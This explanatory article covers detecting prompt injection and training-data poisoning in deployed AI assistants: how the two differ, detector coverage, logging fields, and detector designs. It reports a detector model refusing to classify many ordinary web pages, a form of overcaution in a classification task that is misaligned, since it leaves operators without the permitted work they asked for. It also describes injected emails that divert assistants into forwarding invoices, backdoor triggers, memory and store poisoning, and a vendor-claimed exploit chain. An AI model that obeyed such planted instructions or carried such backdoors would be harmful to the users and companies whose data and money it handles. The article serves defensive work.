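# Detecting prompt injection and training-data poisoning in deployed AI systems

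## How prompt injection differs from training-data poisoning

Prompt injection and training-data poisoning are attacks on AI systems that use a large language model, which produces text, and increasingly commands for other software, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model's response depends on its context and its weights. The context is the text the model has to work from at a given moment: the operator's standing instructions, the user's message, and whatever documents or emails the surrounding software has fetched. In prompt injection, the attacker gets text into the context that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in service. Training-data poisoning changes the weights by placing or altering examples in the training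 data so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants.

Prompt injection and training-data poisoning can look the same from the outside, since in both cases an assistant does something that nobody at the company asked for. Responders have to distinguish them because deleting a malicious email doesn't fix a poisoned model, and retraining a model because of a malicious email is expensive and doesn't address the cause.

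### From training data to a single request

A company might give its staff an assistant that can read their email and send messages for them. The model behind it usually comes from another firm, which trained it on text from a wide range of internet sources. Poisoned data can enter during that training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes training sets that consist of lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace the contents of their pages.

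The developer then tunes the model on a much smaller set of example conversations and human judgements about which of two answers is better. Many people may contribute to this data, so an attacker can be one of them. The company may tune the model again on its own past correspondence, which gives outsiders a third way to poison the model, by writing to the company. In a related attack, model poisoning, a supplier or intruder tampers with the weights directly and passes on a model that already misbehaves. To the company, the result looks much like data poisoning, except that there is no bad training example to find.

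The model's weights stop changing at release. The company writes a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) and connects the model to the mailbox. Any effects of poisoned training data remain in the weights unnoticed. After release, an attacker without access to training can act only through the context.

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize the morning's mail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe the process as a loop. The software puts the system prompt and the request into the context and may add documents from a company store. The model produces a tool call, which is a request to run an outside function, in this case "read the inbox". The software runs it and puts the result back into the context, and the loop starts again. That result includes text written by strangers,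 and if one of the emails contains an instruction to forward certain messages to an outside address, the model may respond with a second tool call that does so. Vassilev and colleagues give this example, along with a version that spreads by having the assistant send the malicious email to everyone in the user's contacts.

### Direct and indirect injection

The user types the unauthorised instruction in a direct injection, while in an indirect injection the model encounters it in content it reads. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists web pages, documents, emails and tickets as carriers for indirect injections. An investigator who traces a direct injection to the account used to enter it should suspect that user. With an indirect injection, the investigator should suspect a third party, because the user whose account shows the strange activity is often the victim.

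Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. The software joins everything into a single sequence of text, and the markers that show where the system prompt ends and an email begins are also text. The model has learned to give these markers weight, but no separate mechanism enforces the boundary, and an email can imitate the tone and layout of an instruction from the operator. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Database programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the user's text separately, but language models have no equally reliable equivalent. Developers can train a model to rank the system prompt above fetched content, which makes injections fail more often but doesn't rule them out.

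A perfect separator would also have to know what the user meant. People ask assistants to act on instructions in documents, such as a configuration file or a colleague's email. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and find that most defences and benchmarks leave them out. The same sentence in an email can be an attack or an order the user wants carried out, depending on who sent it and what the user asked for, so a detector that looks only at the sentence lacks part of the evidence.

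Jailbreaking overlaps with injection. A jailbreak is an attempt, typically by the user, to get past the restrictions on what a model will produce, for instance to obtain instructions for something harmful. A user who types text that overrides the system prompt in order to get forbidden output is doing both. The email attack, however, needs no jailbreak, because the assistant has permission to forward messages. The text need not contain anything offensive or dangerous, so a filter for harmful content may have nothing to flag.

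### What a poisoner wants

Some poisoners want to make a model perform worse overall. In an early example from 2008, researchers showed that a spam filter could start blocking legitimate mail after training on spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack availability poisoning and note that it usually shows up in standard accuracy figures because performance drops so far.

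Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on chosen subjects and leaves its other answers unchanged. The company's assistant might summarise every message competently except those about one supplier. General tests reveal little of this poisoning because the model performs normally on nearly everything they measure.

A backdoor is a behaviour learned in training that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the hidden behaviour can range from writing a bad summary to abandoning all safety restrictions. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or ordinary users would set it off and report the behaviour.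 The attacker has to act twice, first by altering the training data and later by getting the trigger into an input to the running model.

| | Prompt injection | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| When it enters | While the model is running, in a message, email, web page or tool output | During training, and again at any later retraining |
| Where it persists | In the context of one session; longer if a document store or agent memory keeps a copy | In the weights, across all sessions and all copies of the model, sometimes through further tuning |
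| Who is affected | The user whose session includes the text, and anyone whose data that session can reach | Potentially everyone who uses the model, though targeted poisoning and backdoors show only on certain inputs |
| What evidence remains | The text itself and the tool calls that followed, if the operator logged them | The bad examples, if anyone kept the training set, and the model's behaviour on the affected inputs |
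| What undoes it | Removing the text from the context and from any store, then reversing what the assistant did | Returning to earlier weights or retraining on clean data; deleting the bad examples does not change a model that has already learned from them |

### The diagnostic question

If an assistant starts copying invoices to an unknown address, a responder can distinguish prompt injection from training-data poisoning in most cases by checking whether the behaviour stops when the suspect content is removed from the context and the weights are unchanged. The responder takes the logged session and keeps the same model version, system prompt and settings, but removes the suspect email and everything the assistant wrote after reading it, because an injection can go on affecting a session long after the model first reads it. The responder then runs the request again with a dummy in place of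 the real sending function. If the copying stops, the cause was probably in the context. If it continues, the cause is in the weights or in some other piece of context that hasn't been removed yet.

Testing the model without the suspect email can give the wrong answer if the email contained the trigger for a backdoor. Removing the email also removes the trigger, so a poisoned model looks like a clean one that received an injection. If the company can obtain weights it trusts, such as a version from before the suspect training run, it can give that model the same email. An injected instruction will often work there too, because it relies on the ordinary tendency to follow instructions, while a trigger should have no effect. This comparison gives good evidence but not proof, since models also differ in how easily injections sway them. Reading the email can also help, because an injection has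 to contain an instruction in some form, even a well-disguised one, while a trigger can be a phrase that contains no instruction.

Attacks are also hard to reproduce because most deployed models choose their words partly at random. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, and advises investigators to rely mainly on reconstructing events from logs and less on reproducing them. If a responder does rerun a session, one clean run, in which the attack doesn't occur, is weak evidence. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the probability that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When an attack works 30% of the time, a single run is clean 70% of the time even with the malicious email still in place. It takes nine runs to bring the probability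 that all are clean below 5%, or 29 runs if the attack works 10% of the time. The responder therefore has to estimate *p* by running the session repeatedly with the email present before clean runs without it are useful evidence.

### Three borderline cases

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document store for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. Researchers describe planting a malicious document in that store as poisoning, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting the document stops the behaviour it causes. Store poisoning is therefore better classed as injection, although one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it. Some cases don't fit the definition of injection, because a planted document may contain no instruction at all, only false information such as the wrong bank account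 number for a supplier. The model then does what its operator wanted using bad information, and a detector that looks for instructions will find none.

Some assistants keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can plant a false one. Suppose a malicious email leads the assistant to record that an outside address belongs to the finance department. The software loads that note into each new conversation, so the assistant will still go wrong even if the email is gone. A responder who sees the same behaviour in a new session may wrongly conclude that someone has poisoned the weights. Opening a new session is a valid test only if the memory entry is removed too. Like the planted document, this is store poisoning, and it can begin as an ordinary indirect injection.

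A prompt injection can lead to training-data poisoning when the conversation is later used for training. For example, an assistant might obey instructions in a malicious email, which is an injection. If the company tunes the model six months later on logs that include that conversation, the model may learn to behave the same way with no email present, and clearing the context would not remove the learned behavior. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation and an intruder can feed in false sensor signals for the detectors to learn. It is arguable whether the later training counts as poisoning if the attacker never planned it, because the usual definition assumes intent, but the evidence and the repair are the same as for poisoning. The responder needs to clear the context and also find out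 which training runs used the log.

Practical guidance has moved towards treating RAG stores and memory separately. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, has separate sample playbooks for detecting poisoned training data, prompt injection, poisoned RAG stores and memory injection.

### Matching categories in the standard taxonomies

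Security teams label incidents with shared catalogues, three of which matter most here. NIST AI 100-2 dates from March 2025. MITRE ATLAS, kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists attack techniques against AI systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a ranked list of ten risks for language-model applications, and the current edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

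| | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP list (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Direct prompting attacks, NISTAML.018 | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct, AML.T0051.000 | Prompt injection, first |
| Indirect injection | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, AML.T0051.001 | Prompt injection, first |
| Training-data poisoning | Availability (NISTAML.013), targeted (.024) and backdoor poisoning (.021, .023) | Poison Training Data | Data and model poisoning, fifth |
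| Planted content in a store or memory | Knowledge base poisoning, under indirect prompt injection | AI Agent Context Poisoning, for agent memory | Vector and embedding weaknesses, ninth, for document stores |

The catalogues largely agree on how to classify prompt injection and training-data poisoning, but they disagree on attacks against stores such as knowledge bases and agent memory. NIST counts a poisoned knowledge base as a kind of indirect injection. Wang and colleagues group retrieved documents with training sets as "supply-chain" inputs, although the two need different repairs. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), version 5.0.0 of the catalogue added context poisoning as a separate technique, with sub-techniques for an agent's memory and for a single conversation thread.

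ATLAS also has a third kind of injection, called "triggered", which is easy to confuse with a backdoor trigger. MITRE D3FEND's *Triggered*, a page that reproduces the ATLAS entry, describes malicious text that may already be in the victim's systems when a user action or event activates it. This is still an injection, and an investigator can find and delete the text. A backdoor trigger is unrelated and works only because of what the model learned in training.

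Anyone who records these labels should also record the edition. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 66 ATLAS techniques in October 2025 and 84 a month later, with more in February 2026. Since June 2025, Vassilev and colleagues' publication page has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index of NIST codes begins, so it is safer to look up codes in the section headings. The OWASP positions follow the order of SC Media's list of the 2026 risks.

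A high rank also doesn't mean that an attack happens often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners rank prompt injection first, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Some of that gap may exist because attacks are hard to detect. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that when an attacker talks a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network records it as just another successful request.

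### Who receives an alert, and how to score a detector

In a large organisation, noticing that request would be the job of the security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives, investigates and acts on security alerts. Its main tool is a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects and correlates logs and alerts from across the organisation. A SIEM can show the forwarded invoices next to the email that caused them only if it receives the assistant's prompts, fetched content and tool calls.

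A detector's true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. A detector that flags 90 of 100 malicious emails and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which that score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, so a true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

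## Detection coverage across inference endpoints

Detection coverage is the share of endpoints and channels on which a working detector receives the traffic and can raise an alert. An inference endpoint is an address or interface through which a deployed model receives input and returns output, and a channel is one route by which text enters or leaves the model. A detector's true-positive rate describes only the inputs that reach it, so a detector that flags 90% of malicious emails will catch no attacks on an assistant it isn't connected to.

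### The coverage matrix

A security team can measure coverage with a table that has a row for each endpoint and a column for each channel. The rows include public chatbots, internal assistants, unattended batch jobs, agents that use tools for multi-step tasks, AI features in other firms' software, and unregistered deployments set up by staff. Four columns cover inputs: user messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory entries. The other two cover the model's written output and its tool calls. The output columns matter most for detecting a poisoned model, because a backdoor trigger can look harmless in the input.

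A cell counts as covered only if the detector receives the traffic, can read its format, and has an alert path that someone has tested. Format is easy to overlook. *How Model Armor can help protect your AI apps from prompt injections* (Vageria, 2025) reports that Model Armor, a screening service sold by Google, can screen text inside PDFs and Microsoft Office files. A detector that accepts only plain text cannot read a scanned invoice, even if every invoice passes through it.

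The table omits deployments that nobody knows about. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends a complete inventory of production models with the owner, data, risks and importance of each. Teams can find some unlisted deployments through network logs and cloud bills. Finding an unregistered chatbot lowers the coverage figure, even though the team now knows about more of its deployments.

Plain coverage is the number of covered cells divided by the number of cells that exist, leaving out combinations that don't occur, such as memory in a chatbot that keeps none. It treats every cell as equally important. Weighted coverage gives each cell *k* a weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, such as its share of traffic or the damage an attacker could do through it:

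weighted coverage = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* *c<sub>k</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*

Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the cell counts and 0 if it doesn't. The choice of weight can change the result completely, as in this invented company:

| Endpoint | User message | Retrieved document | Tool output | Memory | Model output | Tool call | Share of traffic | Worst plausible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
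| Public chatbot | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – | 70% | $20,000 |
| Internal assistant | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 20% | $180,000 |
| Invoice batch job | – | no | – | – | no | – | 6% | $100,000 |
| Outside note-taking service | no | no | – | – | no | – | 3% | $150,000 |
| Unregistered chatbot, since found | no | – | – | – | no | – | 0.5% | $50,000 |
| Payments agent | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0.5% | $1,500,000 |

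The company has detectors on 9 of its 22 cells, so its unweighted coverage is 41%. Weighted by traffic, coverage is 90%, because the chatbot and the internal assistant handle nine requests in ten. Weighted by damage, it is 10%, because the only agent able to send money has no detector. A manager who sees only the 90% figure would probably think the work was nearly finished.

### From coverage to attacks caught

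Coverage and detector accuracy together determine how many attacks a company catches:

share of attacks caught = Σ *a<sub>k</sub>* *c<sub>k</sub>* *t<sub>k</sub>*

In this sum, *a<sub>k</sub>* is the share of attacks that first become detectable in cell *k*, and *t<sub>k</sub>* is the detector's true-positive rate in that cell. If a detector checks a random tenth of the requests in a cell, *c<sub>k</sub>* is 0.1.

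Suppose the company's detectors have a true-positive rate of 80%. If attacks were distributed like traffic, the company would catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of them. But attackers have reason to prefer the agent that can send money. If 60% of attacks target the payments agent, 10% the other uncovered endpoints and 30% the covered ones, the company would catch only 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. Raising the existing detectors' true-positive rate to 95% would increase that to only 28.5%. Leaving them at 80% and adding a detector to the payments agent that catches half of the attacks there would increase it to 54%.

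The weak point of this calculation is *a<sub>k</sub>*, which no company can measure directly. A company that estimates it from past alerts will conclude that attackers prefer the endpoints with detectors, since only those endpoints produce alerts. It is safer to try several plausible distributions and see which gaps matter in all of them. The sum also counts only one chance to detect each attack. An injected email that gets past the first detector may still cause a tool call that another detector flags, in which case the true figure is higher.

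### Where to place a detector

A company can attach a detector at four points between the user and the tools:

| Position | What the detector receives there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, a server that relays requests between users, applications and models | Requests and responses from every application that uses the gateway | Applications that contact the model directly; what a tool did once it ran |
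| Application code | Each part of the context with its source, and the user's identity and permissions | Other applications, and any route through this one where developers left out the check |
| Model host, the server that runs the model | The complete text the model receives, and the model's internal activity | Where each passage came from, unless the application marks it; what happens after the response |
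| Tool layer, the software that carries out tool calls | The arguments and results of each call | The conversation behind the call; attacks that change only the written answer |

A gateway is often the quickest way to cover many applications, but its coverage depends on its configuration. Vageria's instructions for Apigee, Google's gateway, require the operator to specify which request field contains the user's prompt. If developers later add another field for attachments, the detector may never receive it. Model Armor's reply to the gateway shows separately whether a filter ran and whether it found a match. Operators should log both values, because the absence of a match could mean that the filter didn't run.

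Application code offers the best context for judging an instruction, because it can track whether a sentence came from the user or from a stranger's email. But every development team has to add and maintain the check. Customers often have no access to the model host, because another firm runs it. CoSAI makes model providers responsible for securing the servers and building in standard safeguards, and leaves application-level filtering and incident detection to the customer. A provider's detector should therefore count towards the customer's coverage only if the customer receives its alerts.

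Rein Security, a security vendor, argues from a 2026 case that gateways give too little protection. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the company claims that a major retailer's shopping app screened text in its chat box more strictly than text in its ordinary search field. The chat box had a filter meant to keep conversations to shopping, but users could get around it by typing in the search field. Rein says that its researchers went on to run code on the agent's backend systems, and that the flaws were still there on 16 July, four months after it told the retailer on 13 March 2026. The retailer is unnamed, and the article includes no confirmation from the retailer or an independent researcher, so the case is best treated as a vendor's claim. The gap is still plausible, and a coverage matrix with a single row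 for "shopping assistant" would hide it, so each place where a user can type needs its own row.

Whether a gateway can observe tool calls, content retrieval and the order of an agent's actions depends on where the gateway is, although Rein argues more broadly that gateways cannot observe them. A gateway between the user and the application receives only the opening message and the final answer. One between the application and the model also receives the retrieved text and tool results in the model's context, and the model's requests for tool calls. Neither can confirm what a tool did afterwards, or observe retrieval or tool calls that take place entirely on a provider's servers.

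### Blocking requests or analysing logs later

An inline detector holds each request until it has a result, so it can stop an attack before the model reads the text or a tool runs. It also adds delay, and every false positive interrupts someone's work. The operator must decide in advance whether to allow or block requests if the detector stops working. Allowing them leaves a gap that an attacker might create deliberately, while blocking them all causes an outage.

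A detector that reads logs afterwards doesn't delay responses, so it can use slower methods and examine a whole session at once. It can also search old traffic when researchers describe a new attack. But it can't reverse a payment, so the invented company's payments agent needs an inline check in the tool layer, just before money leaves. Log analysis may be enough for a public chatbot that can only answer questions about opening hours.

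### What the logs need to record

Log analysis and investigation depend on records made before anyone knows of an incident. CoSAI lists twelve fields for these records. The table below gives the question each field answers and its closest match in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity. A span is the record of one operation, such as a single call to a model. "Opt-in" means that the software omits the field unless a developer turns it on.

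| CoSAI field | Question for the investigator | OpenTelemetry equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | In what order did things happen? | Start and end time of each span |
| Identity | Which person or machine account acted? | No user field among the generative AI attributes |
| Prompt text | What did the model read? | Input messages and system instructions, opt-in |
| Completion text | What did the model write, and did it leak anything? | Output messages, opt-in |
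| Model name and version | Which model answered, and had the company approved it? | Requested and responding model |
| Token usage (units of text in and out) | Was someone extracting data in bulk or trying to exhaust the service? | Input and output token counts |
| Latency | Did the response take unusually long? | Length of the span |
| Retrieved documents | Which documents could have carried the injection? | Document identifiers and relevance scores, opt-in |
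| Tool calls | What did the assistant try to do? | Tool name by default; arguments and results opt-in |
| Confidence score | How certain was the model of its output? | None |
| Drift metrics | Have inputs or outputs changed over time? | None |
| Trace and session identifiers | Which events belong together? | Trace identifier, and a conversation identifier where available |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the log would show someone investigating the copied invoices that the assistant used its email tool at 10:14, but it would not include the malicious email, the text the assistant sent or the recipient's address. To rerun the session without the suspect email, a responder needs the opt-in fields and the exact system prompt and settings. CoSAI asks for these elsewhere in its framework, along with the model's raw output, which a rerun may not reproduce.

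Document identifiers are weak evidence on their own because an attacker can edit a web page after the assistant has read it. Storing a copy, or at least a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes), lets investigators check whether the page has changed. OpenTelemetry lets software shorten long messages before logging them, which could cut off an instruction near the end. Its guidance is that developers should manually log tool calls that automatic tools miss.

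The confidence and drift fields are less useful than the others for a single incident. CoSAI suggests that very low confidence can be a sign of an attack, but a model may follow a clear injected instruction with normal confidence. Drift could reveal poisoning that alters many answers, but probably not a backdoor.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now contains only a notice that they have moved to a separate repository, which OpenTelemetry (2026) created in May. TrueFoundry, a vendor, describes the new version as still in development and advises companies to track which version they use. Detection rules that search for a field by name can fail silently when the name changes, so teams should retest them after each update.

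### Privacy and retention of prompt logs

OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts and answers by default because they are often large and can contain personal data. Developers can choose to record the text directly in spans, which suits test systems or storage that already meets privacy rules. For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend storing the text separately and putting only a reference in the span. Engineers can then diagnose a slow response without reading anyone's messages, and investigators can access the text when they need it. Many companies keep spans for only a sample of requests to save money, but OpenTelemetry advises uploading the full text for every request regardless of sampling, since otherwise the one malicious request will probably be missing.

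CoSAI gives no retention periods, but it tells developers to set retention goals when they design the system. The right period depends partly on how long an attack can stay hidden. If an attacker uses an email to plant a false note in an agent's memory in March and the agent first acts on it in June, a company that deletes prompts after 30 days will have the note but not the email. One compromise is to delete full text fairly soon but keep timestamps, account names, model versions, document hashes and tool names for longer. The company can also suspend deletion for affected sessions when an investigation begins. How long it may legally keep personal data varies by country.

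CoSAI recommends recording which user inputs go into later training sets. Without that record, a company can't tell whether a logged injection was used to train a model. CoSAI also warns that attackers can target AI tools that analyse evidence. A log of prompt injections contains instructions written to mislead a model, so an AI assistant that summarises the log should run in isolation, without access to real tools.

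### Minimum settings across an organisation

In a company with dozens of AI applications, some team will eventually switch off a filter that interferes with its work. Central minimum settings are meant to prevent this. In Model Armor, each application can use its own template, a saved choice of filters and of how confident each filter must be before it reports a match. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains how administrators set a minimum, or floor, for an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. Users then cannot save a template that is less strict than the floor. If such a template existed before the floor was set, customers on the higher tiers of Google's security dashboard get a high-severity finding. The documentation gives the example of a template that reports prompt injection only at high confidence when the floor requires reports at low confidence and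 above.

A strict template does not protect an application that never sends its text to Model Armor. Floor settings can close part of this gap by screening traffic within a project without changes to each application. They apply to requests to Google's Gemini models and to Google's MCP servers, which connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol. An administrator can choose to inspect Gemini requests without blocking them, which is a sensible way to measure false positives before turning blocking on. Applications that use another firm's model need their own connection to Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* product page describes an interface that developers can use to screen text for any model.

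Despite their name, an organisation's floor settings can be replaced or disabled by a project, because settings lower in the hierarchy take precedence. An organisation that relies on floor settings has to restrict who can change them in each project and check regularly for overrides. Floor settings also cover only the channels that the service screens. They wouldn't help the invented company's payments agent if it ran on another provider's model and nobody had connected it to the service.

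### Testing whether a cell works

A configuration page can show that a detector is on even when no traffic is reaching it. A security team can check by planting a harmless instruction that the injection detector should flag, much as antivirus teams use a harmless file that their products flag on purpose. The instruction has to enter through the channel being tested. To test retrieved documents on the payments agent, the team replaces the real payment function with a dummy, puts a document containing the instruction in the store and asks a question that retrieves it. Pasting the same text into the chat window would test a different channel.

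The team then traces the test request through the system. If the detector has no record of the request, the traffic isn't reaching it. If it has a record but the filter didn't run, or ran on an empty field, the format is probably the problem. If the filter found a match but no analyst received an alert, the fault is in the alert path. The team should also send an ordinary document by the same route, because a detector that flags everything would pass the first test. Sending identical text through the retailer's search field and chat box would have shown whether Rein's claim was correct.

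A successful test shows that the connections work, but estimating the true-positive rate takes many varied attacks. CoSAI recommends exercises in which a team simulates prompt injection and evaluates its detection, which can contribute to that estimate. Analysts need a way to identify test alerts afterwards, but the detector must not receive any label that makes the test easier to catch than a real attack. After the test, the team also has to remove the planted document and any memory entries it created, and keep the session out of future training data. A new file format or a renamed log field can break detection that used to work, so each "yes" in the matrix should carry the date of its last successful test and go back to "no" after a relevant change until someone repeats the test.

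## Detectors that read text for injected instructions

Once text reaches a detector, the detector has to identify whether it carries an unauthorised instruction. Developers have four main ways to do this: pattern rules, small trained classifiers, a language model that acts as a judge, and methods that test a model or examine its internal state as it processes the text. Each produces a score or a yes-or-no result.

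### Pattern rules

A pattern rule describes suspicious text, usually as a regular expression, which can match many variants of a phrase. One rule might match phrases that tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and another might match web code that hides text from human readers. The software checks an email or web page against each rule and counts the matches, and the operator sets how many trigger an alert. Pattern matching needs no model, so it adds almost no delay, and an analyst can see which rule matched.

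Small changes in formatting can defeat a rule. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, first tried to label test data by searching for the exact text of each injection. The test software had wrapped long lines differently, so the search marked every output containing one common attack as harmless. Software should therefore standardise line breaks and spacing before applying rules.

Rules also cover only the wording that someone thought to include. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 injections from pages read by a deployed browser agent, an assistant that reads web pages and acts on them. They classed only 4,180 of these, about one in nine, as attempts to make a model ignore its previous instructions. About 11% contained no English.

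The browser agent used 25 regular-expression cues and a language-model classifier to flag pages, many of which were probably harmless. Chen and colleagues combined about 603,000 pages flagged by the classifier with a sample of pages that matched the cues, for a total of 1.15 million. After removing duplicates, they had three other language models vote twice on each page. 5.3% of the pages received the four out of six votes needed to count as a real injection. This figure covers both sources together, but even if every confirmed page had come from one source, almost nine in ten of that source's pages would have failed the vote.

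### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of written rules. Developers usually start with a small language model, often with fewer than 300 million weights, and train it on harmless and injected texts to give each text a score between 0 and 1. The default threshold for flagging a text is typically 0.5.

Most of these models can read only 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Some software cuts off anything longer, so the detector never reads the end of a long document. Prompt Guard 2, a pair of classifiers from Meta, instead splits long text into segments of 512 tokens. Liu scored each segment and used the highest score for the whole text, because in an average, 20 harmless pages would outweigh one malicious paragraph. Some detectors overlap their segments so that a boundary is less likely to split an instruction.

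Scoring a document by its highest-scoring segment makes false positives more likely for long documents. If each harmless segment had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and segments were independent, a harmless document with 20 segments would have a false-positive probability of 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 2%. Segments of one document tend to resemble each other, so the real figure will differ. Operators should therefore set the threshold using whole documents of realistic length.

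A classifier can also learn the wrong lesson from its examples. If most injected pages in the training data come from forums and most harmless pages from news sites, it may learn to recognise forums. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained their classifier, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. For an attacked page *x*<sup>+</sup> and its clean copy *x*<sup>−</sup>, training minimises

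½[BCE(*f*(*x*<sup>+</sup>), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*<sup>−</sup>), 0)] + λ log(1 + exp(*m* − *f*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) + *f*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)))

Here *f* is the raw score before conversion to a probability. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label. The last term, weighted by λ, adds a penalty unless the attacked page scores at least *m* above its clean copy. Since the two pages share a topic and layout, the gap between their scores can come only from the injection.

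### A language model as judge

Classifiers usually read the suspect text alone. A judge can also take the user's request into account. In Liu's version, the software gives a general-purpose language model the request and one tool output, and asks whether the output contains text meant to push the assistant beyond that request. The score comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the first word of its answer:

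score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. A judge that returns only a label gives the operator no score to adjust.

A judge that sees the user's request can in principle distinguish a colleague's email that the user wants the assistant to act on from an email that diverts the assistant. But which attacks the judge catches depends on what it is asked. Liu asked about unrequested actions and tasks. One judge, built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, caught 69% and 61% of two kinds of attack involving code, but only 1% of injections that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu tried only one prompt, so a better one might close some of that gap.

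Operators also need a rule for pages that a detector refuses to classify. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to classify web pages in HTML form, it refused 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones. Counting every refusal as an alert gave a false-positive rate of 23.6%. Excluding refusals lowered the rate to 6.5% but left 42% of the attacked pages unclassified.

A separate call that checks text for injections can catch attacks that the assistant would obey, even when both use the same model. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, the same model had flagged that page when classifying it.

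### Detectors that use a model's behaviour or internals

*DataSentinel* (2025) checks whether the suspect text can distract a model from a simple task. The defender writes an instruction whose correct answer, the secret key, is known in advance, such as an instruction to repeat a random word. The software puts the suspect text after that instruction and runs the model. The detector flags the text if the key is missing from the response, so the defender has no threshold to set.

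An ordinary model might repeat the key even when the text contains an injection, and the attack would go undetected. The developers therefore fine-tune the testing model to return the key only when the text is clean. During training, they alternate between finding contaminated text that the model misses and adjusting the model to catch it.

This test works poorly on text that is supposed to contain instructions. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports false-positive rates of 37% to 40% for the test on ordinary questions to a recipe assistant. A user's question is itself an instruction, so it can distract the testing model just as an injection would.

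Other detectors read the model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly it draws on each earlier token as it processes the next one. A model computes these numbers in many parallel units called heads, arranged in layers. The detector in *Attention Tracker* (2024) uses a set *H* of heads whose attention tends to move away from the original instruction when an injection is present. Its focus score is the average attention that these heads give to the instruction *I*:

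FS = (1/|*H*|) Σ<sub>(*l*,*h*)∈*H*</sub> Attn<sup>*l*,*h*</sup>(*I*)

where *l* is the layer and *h* the head. A score below the threshold suggests an injection. Its developers call the method training-free, but *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that choosing the heads requires labelled examples of harmless and malicious text. The method also assumes that attacks always draw attention away from the instruction.

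*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses attention from every head and tries to determine whether an instruction conflicts with the task. The paper gives the example of a writing assistant whose grammar tool returns the advice "simplify complex sentences", which is an instruction but helps with what the user wanted. AlignSentinel therefore sorts inputs into three classes: those with a conflicting instruction, those with an instruction that fits the task, and those with no relevant instruction.

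For a tool output, AlignSentinel records the attention between each of its tokens and each token of the user's request. For a user's message, it uses the system prompt in place of the request. It takes one number from every attention head, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 numbers for each pair of tokens. In the more accurate version, a small network processes each pair's numbers before the software averages the results. A final step then assigns a probability to each of the three classes, and AlignSentinel chooses the most probable one.

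Jia and colleagues report that their detector's false-positive and miss rates, averaged over eight kinds of application, were 5% or lower on three open models. On a separate benchmark of direct injections, the more accurate version missed up to 10%. In their tests, Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100% of indirect injections. The detector's developers ran these comparisons themselves, mostly on data they generated with GPT-4o, and Liu's tests of Prompt Guard 2 gave much better results. Results for *Attention Tracker* vary just as widely. It missed at least 49% of direct injections in every kind of application that Jia and colleagues tested, but no more than 5.33% of attacks in the main tests by Wang, Xiao and colleagues on a Llama model.

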